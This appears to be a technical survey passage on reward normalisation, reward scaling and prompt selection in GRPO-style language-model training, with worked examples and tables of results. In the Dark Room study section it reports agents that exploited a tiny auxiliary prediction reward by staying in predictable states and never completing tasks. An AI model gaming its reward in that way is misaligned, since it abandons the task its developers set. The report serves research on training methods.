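In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a small advantage for group division. They trained models to recommend films in reply to Reddit requests, with a reward of 1 for each title that someone in the thread had suggested. With the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the model's list of 20 films included 22.5% of people's suggestions under group division and 21.8% under batch division. Larger models did about equally well with either.

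Simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, allow a cleaner test because each run takes little compute. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (November 2026) reports that mean scores with and without the division were within 0.003 of each other at every batch size on all tasks but one. On the tasks where the standard deviation was found to be similar across groups, its 95th percentile was at most about three times its 5th. The division then scales every group by a similar factor, which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

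For pass/fail rewards and groups of 8 or 16, the choice between dividing and not dividing therefore seems minor. The reweighting is at most twofold, the measured differences favour each option in some comparisons, and few of the comparisons tuned the learning rate separately for each option. Dividing is reasonable if hard prompts with occasional successes are improving too slowly. Not dividing makes more sense if the goal is the average pass rate and gains on some prompts seem to reduce accuracy on others. Dividing may also worsen calibration. Ge and colleagues cite work by Bereket and Leskovec in which removing the division improved a model's probability estimates but slowed optimisation.

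### When the scores are nearly equal

The reweighting stays small for pass/fail scores because the standard deviation of a mixed group has a lower limit, which is about 0.24 for 16 answers. The standard deviation of graded scores can be as small as the scorer's precision allows, so the reweighting can be much larger.

If four answers score 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, the mean is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give exactly the same advantages. *ViRA* (2026) proves that the average squared advantage is 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

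Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies errors in the scores along with the real differences. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that a small error of fixed size disturbs the advantages more as the group's standard deviation shrinks. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.005, they shift the advantages in the group with scores of 0 and 1 by only about 0.01. In a group of four equally good answers, the errors are the only differences between the scores, so the division turns them into advantages of ordinary size, as it does with dithering noise in a tied group.

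Consistent errors, unlike random ones, do not average out. If a reward model scores longer answers 0.005 higher, this bias has almost no effect on the update when the answers in a group clearly differ in quality, but it determines the whole update when they do not.

Small terms that the developer added on purpose can dominate in the same way. *ViRA* trains models that examine large images by zooming in, and it considers a reward for correctness minus a tiny penalty for extra zooms. If all 12 answers in a group are correct and only one is penalized, that answer gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1.

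A KL penalty subtracted from the reward before normalisation is another such term. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in the penalty, and GRPO scales those differences up to a standard deviation of one. Yao and colleagues show that subtracting the penalty before normalisation changes the arcsine objective, and report that training collapsed when they did so. They recommend computing the advantage from the reward alone and adding the penalty afterwards.

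Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they replaced their pass/fail reward with the share of people in the thread who had suggested a title. If one list in a group contains a film that 1 person out of 40 named, and the other lists contain no suggested films, the first list earns the same advantage as if all 40 had named the film. One run with Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. With the same reward, the model kept improving when they divided by the standard deviation of the batch instead.

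This was a worst case. A small spread does no harm if the small differences are real. When Li and colleagues controlled list length, Qwen3.5-2B trained normally on the fractional reward, and group division again did slightly better than batch division (22.5% against 22.0%).

### A floor, a batch standard deviation or no division

Suppose a batch consists of the group with scores of 0.70 and 0.71 and the group with scores of 0 and 1. The available remedies give these advantages:

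| Method | Scores of 0.70 and 0.71 | Scores of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | ±1 | ±1 |
| Group standard deviation, with a floor of 0.1 | ±0.05 | ±1 |
| Batch standard deviation | ±0.014 | ±1.41 |
| No division | ±0.005 | ±0.5 |

To choose among them, a developer can record the standard deviation of each group's rewards, leave out groups whose rewards are all equal, and compare the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the two are within a factor of about three, as in most of the control tasks, the choice will matter little. If they are further apart, it helps to read some answers from the groups with the smallest standard deviations.

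A floor replaces any group standard deviation below a chosen value with that value. It suits a run in which the scores in most groups differ by well over the scorer's own error, but those in a minority do not. The developer can estimate that error by scoring the same answers several times or, if the scorer always gives the same answer the same score, from the gaps between the scores of answers that people consider equally good. A floor of 0.1 would not affect pass/fail rewards in groups of up to 98 answers, because any group of that size containing both passes and failures has a standard deviation above 0.1.

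Standard implementations already add a small constant to the denominator, but only to prevent division by zero. The code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds 0.000001, and Li and colleagues add 0.0001. Even the larger constant would only reduce the advantages in the example from 1 to 0.98.

Dividing by the batch standard deviation preserves the ratio between any two advantages in a batch. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that scaling by a constant shared across the batch leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a guarantee that does not extend to factors that vary by prompt. This remedy suits runs where the spread of scores varies widely between prompts and a wider spread reflects larger differences in quality. It also adjusts automatically if the overall scale of the scores drifts.

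The mean should still come from the group. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts the group mean and then normalises over the batch. When *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) used batch normalisation alone, the advantages depended mostly on how difficult each search query was, and the model learned almost nothing.

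Dividing by the batch standard deviation inflates advantages when most groups are tied. If only a tenth of the groups contain any differences in reward, the standard deviation of the centred rewards across the batch is about a third of its value within those groups, so their advantages become about three times as large. Adam partly offsets this, but a sudden change in the share of tied groups still changes the size of the updates. If the batch standard deviation falls steadily while the reward's units stay the same, that is a reason to use a fixed multiplier instead.

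Some evidence favors the fixed multiplier over group division when rewards are graded. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Group division gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by 6 gives the first group −3, 0 and +3, and the second −0.3, 0 and +0.3. In training on open-ended tasks, the model improved faster and reached a higher peak reward with the fixed multiplier. The fixed multiplier also gave larger updates wherever the scores differed widely, so the gain may be partly due to a higher effective learning rate.

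In the retrieval experiments, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation also gave the best results, but only when the advantages were suitably scaled afterwards. A developer who removes the division has to set that scale by hand and revisit it whenever the reward changes.

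## Setting the reward scale and combining several rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how the answers rank, but it can change training, depending on what else is in the update. A KL penalty matters most because it does not scale with the reward.

### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

Let π* be the best policy for one prompt, the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β·log(π*(y)/πref(y)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for π* gives:

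π*(y) = πref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to control theory in the 2000s and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

The formula for the best policy depends on the rewards only through r/β, so doubling all rewards has the same effect on that policy as halving β. The gradient with rewards 2r and coefficient β points in the same direction as the gradient with rewards r and coefficient β/2, but is exactly twice as large.

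The formula also implies that the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by exp(margin/β). At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and a margin of 0.5 by about 148. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at β = 0.001, a margin of only 0.1 multiplies them by more than 10⁴³. R1-Zero was trained with that coefficient. Real runs stop long before they reach such odds, so a penalty this weak is a poor guide to the final policy.

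A larger reward scale helps a better answer overtake a more common one. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1, and their log-probabilities under the reference model are −4.05 and −5.95. The best policy gives the rarer answer a higher probability only if β is below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Two answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds at any reward scale or β.

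A developer who changes reward models therefore has to reset β. If the new model's margins are four times as large, β must also be four times as large to keep the same balance.

This equivalence fails in GRPO if the penalty is a separate loss term. Doubling the rewards then has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it, while halving β still weakens the penalty. The division also makes the balance between reward and penalty differ between prompts. In a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, it makes the penalty 200 times weaker relative to the reward. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before the division would restore the equivalence, but Yao and colleagues saw training collapse with that arrangement.

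### What cancels the scale when there is no penalty

Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying all rewards by 10 hardly changes the step unless the gradients are so small that the constant Adam adds to the divisor matters. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, measured this in agents that play Atari games. The updates stayed about the same size across large losses and shrank only when the losses were small.

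Gradient clipping limits the length of the whole batch's gradient, often to 1, as in *VinePPO* (2024). It removes the effect of reward scale only when the gradient exceeds the limit. If two batches have gradients of length 0.5 and 2, clipping leaves 0.5 and 1. With rewards ten times larger, the lengths are 5 and 20, and clipping reduces both to 1, so the batches get equal weight.

Clipping, like Adam, acts on the gradient after it has been summed over prompts, so it cannot correct differences in scale between them. The Atari experiments show the same limitation with several objectives. Rescaling made little difference to an agent with one value prediction, but helped a lot when ten predictions with different scales shared a network. Group normalisation does even out the scale across prompts, but it has the side effects described in the previous section.

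### From PopArt to advantage normalisation

Scores in Atari games differ by orders of magnitude, so DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which removed the difference between large and small rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) replaced clipping with PopArt, which normalises the value network's training targets to mean zero and variance one, and adjusts the network's last layer whenever the normalisation changes. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), one agent learned 57 games from unclipped rewards. Its median score was 101% of human performance with PopArt and close to 0% without it.

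Normalization that closely tracks recent scales can backfire. In the game Asterix, the score counter resets at a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent using PopArt repeatedly collapsed there. Later Atari agents mostly compressed large targets with a fixed function instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

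Researchers training language models with PPO adopted simpler methods. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an optional step from 2019 code that divides the rewards in a minibatch by their standard deviation but keeps their mean. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compared several such steps on a 7-billion-parameter model. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. Normalising and clipping either the rewards or the advantages made training steadier, but some of the steadier runs still showed signs of a later collapse. Higher rewards also did not mean better answers.

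Advantage normalisation is the older scaling method that has lasted. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a training library, normalises rewards and then advantages over the whole batch in PPO. The *grpo trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library lists division by the group's standard deviation as the default, with the batch's standard deviation or no division as options. PopArt does not apply to GRPO or RLOO because they have no value network. Reward clipping is unnecessary when the reward is pass/fail.

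### Why weights alone do not set priorities

Developers often want answers that are correct, have the right format and are a reasonable length. They usually score each property separately and add the weighted scores. Each score then affects the ranking within a group of answers in proportion to its weight times its spread in that group. If all the answers in a group get the same score for a property, that property doesn't affect their ranking, however large its weight.

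*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the third has a variance of 14.2 and the total a variance of 15.6. The third reward therefore supplies 91% of the variance GRPO normalises by and also largely determines which answers score above the mean.

Suppose instead that the reward is correctness plus 0.1 times a style score. Four answers are all correct, and their style scores are 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7. The totals, 1.05 and 1.07, differ by only 0.02, but GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. The update therefore depends entirely on style, and cutting the style weight to 0.01 would leave the advantages the same.

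This magnification can be useful. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Under GRPO, 76% of the model's answers on a test benchmark had the correct format, averaged over five runs, compared with none when training omitted the division by the standard deviation. The division probably helped because it gave the format reward full weight in groups where every answer had the same correctness reward.

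### The Dark Room study

The same magnification can destroy a policy. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. At each step it also predicted features of what it would observe next, and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These changes add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, or 1% of the reward for success.

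When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them and the small rewards supply the only differences. Let s be an attempt's total change in accuracy, s̄ and σₛ its mean and standard deviation over the group, and c the coefficient. If the prediction reward supplies most of the spread, the advantage is:

A = c·(s − s̄) / (c·σₛ) = (s − s̄) / σₛ

The prediction reward's coefficient cancels, so the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 whether Wang set it to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. All three runs ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. The agents learned to stay in predictable situations, where their predictions were perfect but they never finished a task. This produced more groups in which every attempt failed, which gave the prediction reward still more influence.

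For the 4-billion-parameter model, success rates over 140 games were:

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Group standard deviation | 42.9% |
| Yes | Group standard deviation | 0.7% |
| Yes | Group standard deviation, leaving out groups with only failures | 40.7% |
| Yes | Each reward separately | 27.9% |
| Yes | No division | 52.9% |
| No | No division | 57.9% |

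Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still did not help. Random rewards with the same variance lowered the success rate without causing a collapse, so the collapse also depended on the agent's ability to exploit the reward. Reducing the coefficient to zero or removing the division did not restore a policy that had already collapsed. Runs with PPO, RLOO or normalisation over the whole batch did not collapse.

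The algebra applies to any group in which every attempt gets the same main reward, but the severity may be specific to this set-up. The software normalised the rewards from every step of four attempts together, up to 200 values, so advantages could reach about 14. With one reward for each of four answers, the same formula limits advantages to 1.5. Most variants ran only once, and all used Qwen3 models.

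### Averaging many criteria

Rubrics combine more components than most rewards. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, sorted the criteria of HealthBench, a set of medical questions, into five classes such as accuracy and completeness. They sampled 16 answers per question from Qwen3-4B. The reward variance among the 16 answers to each question averaged between 0.16 and 0.20 for the individual classes, but 0.10 for the weighted average of all criteria.

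Averaging reduces variance because an answer that does well on one class often does less well on another. If M classes have equal weights, the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the average has variance:

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If five uncorrelated classes each have variance σ², their average has a variance of σ²/5. The measured standard deviation falls by only about a quarter, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between classes. These figures assume that the classes have equal variances. If two uncorrelated classes have variances of 1 and 0.01, their average has a variance of about 0.25, far above the smaller one.

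Lan and colleagues then trained on one class at a time, switching between stages. For four model sizes, this raised the final score by 0.011 to 0.026 over training on the average. They attribute the gain partly to the higher variance, but their version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinkage. A better explanation may be that an answer's strength in accuracy no longer offsets its weakness in completeness. Averaging also reduces independent errors in the judge's verdicts, an advantage that the variance figures don't show.

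### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the method from Liu, Dong and colleagues, changes the order of operations:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by that reward's weight and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums over the whole batch.

The weights now limit how much a small reward can contribute. In the style example, before the third step, the advantages are:

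| Method | Style, weight 0.1, all answers correct | Style, weight 0.01, all answers correct | Correctness, half of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then divide by group standard deviation | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Divide each reward separately, then add | ±0.1 | ±0.01 | ±1 |
| Add, no division | ±0.01 | ±0.001 | ±0.5 |

In the first column, separate normalisation still makes style ten times larger than its raw size. This fits Wang's result, where separate normalisation prevented the collapse but left the agent worse than with no prediction reward.

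In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76% to 81%. Hu and colleagues found that GDPO's average coding accuracy was about the same as GRPO's for three model sizes and 1.6 points higher for the fourth. Their method was more accurate than both at every size. It divides the total by the square root of the sum of the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. When only style varies, that divisor is 1, so the method does not magnify small differences.

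The GDPO paper also argues that its method separates answers that GRPO treats as equal. In one of its examples, three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. But with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel, so the answers still tie. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that GDPO still adds up conflicting rewards, so their gradients can interfere.

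Two goals can also differ in how easy they are to learn even when their rewards have equal spread. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to give correct answers of at most 4,000 tokens, halving the weight on length barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

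### Setting weights from measured spreads

The answers that a developer samples to measure reward spread can also be used to set the weights.

1. Score each component separately and compute its variance within each group. Average the variances over groups and take the square root to get a typical spread.
2. Decide how much each component should count relative to the main one, and divide by its spread. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and a spread of 0.4, and style has a spread of 0.05. For style to count a fifth as much as correctness, its weighted spread should be 0.08, so its weight should be 1.6.
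3. Check the extremes. If style scores within a group differ by at most 0.3, style can add at most 0.48 at this weight, so a correct answer always outranks a wrong one. At a weight of 4, it would not.
4. Look at the groups in which correctness ties. If all the answers are correct, it may be reasonable to let style decide. If all are wrong, giving the style reward only to correct answers makes the group tie completely, so it has no effect. This also removes any help from a reward that was supposed to guide a policy that always fails. Such a reward is safer without division by the group's standard deviation.
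5. Set β for the combined reward, then run a short trial and plot each component separately. If an easy component rises while the main one falls, make the easy reward conditional on the main one before trying smaller weights.

These weights are for algorithms that add the rewards before normalising. GDPO already divides each reward by its spread, so with GDPO the developer would enter the intended ratio of 1 to 0.2 directly. The spreads will change during training either way, but recomputing the weights automatically is risky. Once the policy always gets the format right, the format reward's spread approaches zero, so its weight would grow without limit and magnify any remaining scoring errors.

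## Choosing prompts on which the answers differ in reward

A group whose answers all get the same total reward contributes nothing to the reward gradient, however carefully a developer weights the parts of the reward. For pass/fail rewards, the chance of such a tie is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, as given earlier. In a group of eight, this is 43% at a pass rate of either 10% or 90%, and the tied answers are almost always all failures in the first case and all successes in the second.

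### How the share of tied groups changes

As the policy improves, a hard prompt first becomes useful and later becomes too easy. In the table, training multiplies the odds of success on each of five prompts by 10 and then by 100. The entries are the probabilities that all eight answers in a group get the same reward.

| Pass rate at the start | At the start | Odds × 10 | Odds × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
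| 1% | 92% | 46% | 1% |
| 10% | 43% | 1% | 50% |
| 50% | 1% | 47% | 92% |
| 90% | 43% | 92% | 99% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Average | 54% | 57% | 68% |

The average share of groups whose answers all get the same reward hardly changes at first, because prompts that have just become solvable replace those the policy has mastered. Then it rises, as it did in Xu and Ding's GRPO run. Early on, most of these groups contain only failed answers, and later most contain only correct ones, so it helps to log the two kinds separately.

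The advantages in a tied group are all zero, but the group can still move the policy if the loss has a separate KL penalty, which acts on every group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this effect by running GRPO on only 190 MATH problems, on each of which 512 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had all passed or all failed. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. In an ordinary batch, where other prompts have already moved the policy away from the reference model, tied groups pull it back toward that model. Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, tied groups only waste computation.

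### Resampling until every group is mixed

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, introduced the simplest remedy, called dynamic sampling:

1. Sample a group of answers for each prompt in a batch.
2. Discard the groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails.
3. Continue with new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups.

If the answers in a share z of groups all get the same reward, finding one mixed group takes 1/(1 − z) groups on average, or about 2.2 at z = 54% and 3.2 at 68%. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) reports that dynamic sampling generated 2.4 to 2.9 times as many answers as GRPO over 300 updates and raised average accuracy on mathematics by 1.6 to 1.7 points. But with that many answers, GRPO could have made more than twice as many updates.

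Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, instead gave both methods 16 generated answers per question. DAPO's average accuracy then exceeded GRPO's by less than 0.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, 0.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.4 points on coding. DAPO also changes the clipping, so the filter may not account for all of these gains.

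Dropping groups whose answers all have the same reward does not change the balance between prompts in the reward gradient, because those groups would have added zero and each prompt still supplies mixed groups as often as before. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that refilling the batch with mixed groups only multiplies the expected update by 1/(1 − z), where z is the share of tied groups. This factor doubles from 2.5 to 5 as the share rises from 60% to 80%, though Adam offsets part of the increase.

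### Predicting which prompts will be useful

*MMR1*, which trains models to reason about images, chooses prompts before generating the training answers. Each prompt's score is a weighted sum of p̂(1 − p̂) and a measure of how much the prompt's answers differ in wording, where p̂ is the prompt's measured pass rate. The sampler draws part of each batch in proportion to these scores and the rest uniformly, so that every prompt can still be drawn. Because the scores go out of date, the policy periodically answers every training prompt again. For 15,000 prompts with eight answers each, this takes 120,000 answers, about as many as are generated in 59 training steps with 256 groups of eight answers per step.

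The paper justifies the method with a variance–progress theorem. For a small enough learning rate η, the expected gain in reward from one step on a prompt is at least:

(η · c / 4) · reward variance

The proof assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at least c times the reward variance, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove. For the two-answer policy, the squared gradient divided by the reward variance is p(1 − p). This ratio falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and approaches 0 as p does, so no single positive c works for every policy. The theorem gives a reason to prefer prompts of medium difficulty, but its guarantee is weak where the better answer is rare.

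Okonkwo and colleagues avoid the periodic refresh by predicting pass rates from answers that training generates anyway. They measure difficulty as ψ = arcsin(√p), which is half the quantity that GRPO maximises with very large groups. Away from pass rates of 0 and 1, an estimate of ψ from n answers has a variance of about 1/(4n), whatever the pass rate. The probability of a tied group also has a simple upper bound:

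exp(−G·ψ²) + exp(−G·(π/2 − ψ)²)

When p = 0.1 and G = 8, the bound is 43.7% and the true value is 43.0%. Their sampler, ARCUS, uses these formulas as follows.

1. For each prompt, keep an estimate of ψ and its uncertainty. Raise the estimate between visits, because the policy is improving.
2. Score each prompt by how close it is to a target difficulty, multiplied by its predicted chance of giving a mixed group.
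3. Draw 25% more prompts than the batch needs, favouring high scores, and update only on the mixed groups.
4. Move the target towards harder prompts as long as the predicted share of mixed groups stays within three percentage points of the best achievable.

With groups of eight, the target settled at a pass rate of about 29%. With groups of 16, which tie less often, it settled at 18%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results after 300 updates were:

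| Method | Answers generated | Mixed groups among those generated | Hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.61 million | 47% | 19.8 | 44.1% |
| Dynamic sampling | 1.48 million | 41% | 41.6 | 45.7% |
| ARCUS without extra prompts | 0.61 million | 81% | 20.0 | 46.2% |
| ARCUS with 25% extra prompts | 0.77 million | 79% | 24.1 | 46.9% |

Given the same amount of generation, ARCUS scored 2.1 to 2.2 points higher than GRPO on all three models in the study. Reinforcement learning results are seldom this uniform, so a developer should reproduce the gain on a small run before relying on its size. The formulas don't depend on this result and are easy to check by hand.

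### Giving hard prompts more answers

Zhang and colleagues keep the prompts and vary the number of answers. Their method, AERO, starts with eight answers per question and has an average budget of 16.

- If all eight fail, it samples two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. It then trains on one correct and one wrong answer.
- If some pass but fewer than half, it keeps the correct answers and an equal number of wrong ones.
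- If at least half pass, but not all, it keeps all eight.
- If the group still ties, it replaces the observed pass rate with (successes + 1)/(answers + 2) and trains on four of the answers. After eight failures the estimate is 0.1, so each failure scores 0.1 below it.

On average, 4.6 answers per question reach the update. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this gave:

| Method | Minutes per step | Compute per step (petaFLOP) | Average accuracy |
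|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 16 answers | 34.3 | 3,627 | 34.0% |
| DAPO, 16 answers | 26.1 | 2,722 | 34.1% |
| AERO, 16 answers on average | 19.1 | 1,811 | 34.5% |
| GRPO, 8 answers | 23.7 | 1,863 | 32.1% |

AERO's lead over GRPO with 16 answers could easily be chance (p = 0.28), but it clearly beat GRPO with eight answers at nearly equal compute. On coding problems it also beat GRPO with 16 answers, by 26.4% to 23.8%. All of the compute savings come from the update, since the methods with 16 answers generate the same number of answers. The savings would be smaller in runs where answers are long and generating them takes most of the compute.

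Trimming the groups also changes the weight of each prompt. With one success in 16 answers, GRPO multiplies the contrast between correct and wrong answers by 0.24. AERO trims the group to one success and one failure, which raises the factor to 0.5, the same as for a prompt that the policy solves half the time. AERO therefore gives even more weight to rare successes than GRPO does, and compares each with one failure instead of 15.

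### Changing the prompt

On open-ended tasks, ties often arise because a prompt is too easy for the policy. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes such prompts harder. At the start of each epoch, a tutor model compares two of the policy's answers to each prompt. If it rates them equally good and finds no meaningful weaknesses in either, it adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric.

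One prompt asked for a friendly email reminding an employee that absences of over two days need a doctor's note. Every answer scored 100. The tutor then added a request to name the relevant company policy. On the original criteria alone, the new answers averaged 92.5 with a standard deviation of 14.9, so the added request also made the original criteria harder to meet.

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 prompts for three epochs, with Qwen3-8B as both tutor and judge. GPT-5-mini then scored the policies on three instruction-following benchmarks:

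| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 50.5 |
| Fixed prompts, rubrics adapted to the policy | 51.0 |
| Prompts made harder without looking at the policy | 50.2 |
| Tutor | 52.0 |

The standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.4, so the tutor's lead is small but probably real. The method requires two extra answers per prompt in each epoch, plus running the tutor. Choosing prompts by low reward variance gave a worse policy than choosing them by the tutor's comparison, and a slightly worse one than choosing them at random. With continuous scores, low variance can mean that the answers are equally mediocre, in which case adding requirements does not help.

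### Template collapse in agents

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, connect low reward variance with a failure they call template collapse. An agent's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next, but it depends less and less on the task. They describe this with an identity from information theory, in which X is the input and Z the reasoning:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning Z, and H(Z | X) is its variety for a given input X. Ordinary entropy monitoring tracks H(Z | X). The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, I(X; Z) falls towards zero while H(Z | X) stays high.

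To detect reasoning that ignores the input, Wang and colleagues compute how likely each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch, and count how often its own prompt gives the highest likelihood. With 64 prompts, this would happen only 1.6% of the time if the reasoning ignored the input. Across their runs, a related estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. In runs without filtering, mutual information fell before the success rate did.

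They explain this with the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, which limits the task gradient when the reward's standard deviation is small. The KL and entropy terms have no such limit. When they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. The KL and entropy terms therefore dominate on low-variance prompts, and they act the same way whatever the task.

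They also derive a noise bound. Suppose each reward is the answer's true mean reward plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. Let the signal-to-noise ratio be the length of the true gradient divided by the root-mean-square error of its estimate from G answers. Then, with RV for the reward variance:

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √G · √RV / σ

This bound cannot show that noise dominates. RV includes the noise, so it is never below σ², and the bound is never below √G, which is 4 for 16 answers. A small change to the proof gives a more useful result. The noise averages out of the true gradient, so only the variance of the mean rewards, RV − σ², limits its length:

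signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √G · √(RV − σ²) / σ

With RV = 1, σ² = 0.9 and 16 answers, the published bound is 4.2 and the tighter one is 1.3. If all the answers are equally good, the tighter bound is zero, no matter how widely the noise spreads their scores.

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the fewest that together supply 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 1 and five zeros, the filter keeps the first two. It needs no extra answers, and it shortened training steps by 26% to 41%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the highest success rates during training were:

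| Method | Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | FrozenLake (navigation) | MetaMathQA | Countdown (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% | 67.0% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| PPO with filter | 28.9% | 77.9% | 93.2% | 97.9% |
| GRPO | 12.1% | 70.9% | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| GRPO with filter | 21.1% | 67.9% | 92.4% | 97.9% |

In a more direct test, separate agents each trained on one quarter of the prompts in each batch. On Sokoban, the success rate was 21.1% for the agent trained on the quarter with the highest reward variance and 11.0% for the agent trained on the quarter with the lowest. Mutual information was also higher with the high-variance prompts.

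The exact gains are uncertain, because the filtered agent's peak ranges from 24% to 38% across the paper's experiments in what appear to be the same Sokoban settings. The role of the KL and entropy terms is also less clear than the paper's explanation implies, since changing their strength mostly altered entropy and seldom restored mutual information. The evidence for removing low-variance prompts is stronger than the evidence that these terms cause the collapse.

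The filter helps when reward variance differs widely between prompts. In two Sokoban settings, the standard deviation of the variances was greater than their mean, and success rose by 3.2 and 4.6 points. In a FrozenLake setting, the standard deviation was a third of the mean, and success fell by 5.0 points. These are only three cases, but a developer can compute the ratio of standard deviation to mean from a single batch.

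### Learning from tied groups

Some researchers use tied groups instead of discarding them. RL-ZVP, from *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), gives positive advantages to the answers in an all-correct group and negative advantages to those in an all-wrong group. The size of each token's advantage depends on the policy's entropy at that token.

Leaving the entropy weighting aside, suppose that tied groups get advantages of +c if all correct and −c if all wrong. Averaged over many groups, they add this to the update:

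c · (pᴳ⁻¹ + (1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹) · ∇p

This points towards a higher pass rate, so tied groups carry some signal. With p = 0.01, G = 8 and c = 0.1, it adds about 4% to the signal GRPO gets from mixed groups. If all answers have gradients of similar length, it also adds about 12% to the variance of the estimate, so the update becomes slightly less reliable. If the policy can never solve the prompt, ∇p is zero and only noise remains. Entropy weighting changes which tokens move most, but entropy measures how uncertain the policy was at a token, not whether its choice was right.

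Zhang and colleagues tested adding only their adjusted pass rate to GRPO. Average accuracy rose from 31.8% to 32.2%, and gradients became about 1.5 times as long. One would expect longer gradients from extra noise as well as from extra signal.

When all of the policy's answers to a prompt fail, help from a teacher or a reference solution is more promising, because it supplies information those answers lack. The partial solutions that Qu and colleagues put into their prompts worked this way. This approach requires a correct solution for each such prompt, or a stronger model that can write one.

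### What selection can distort

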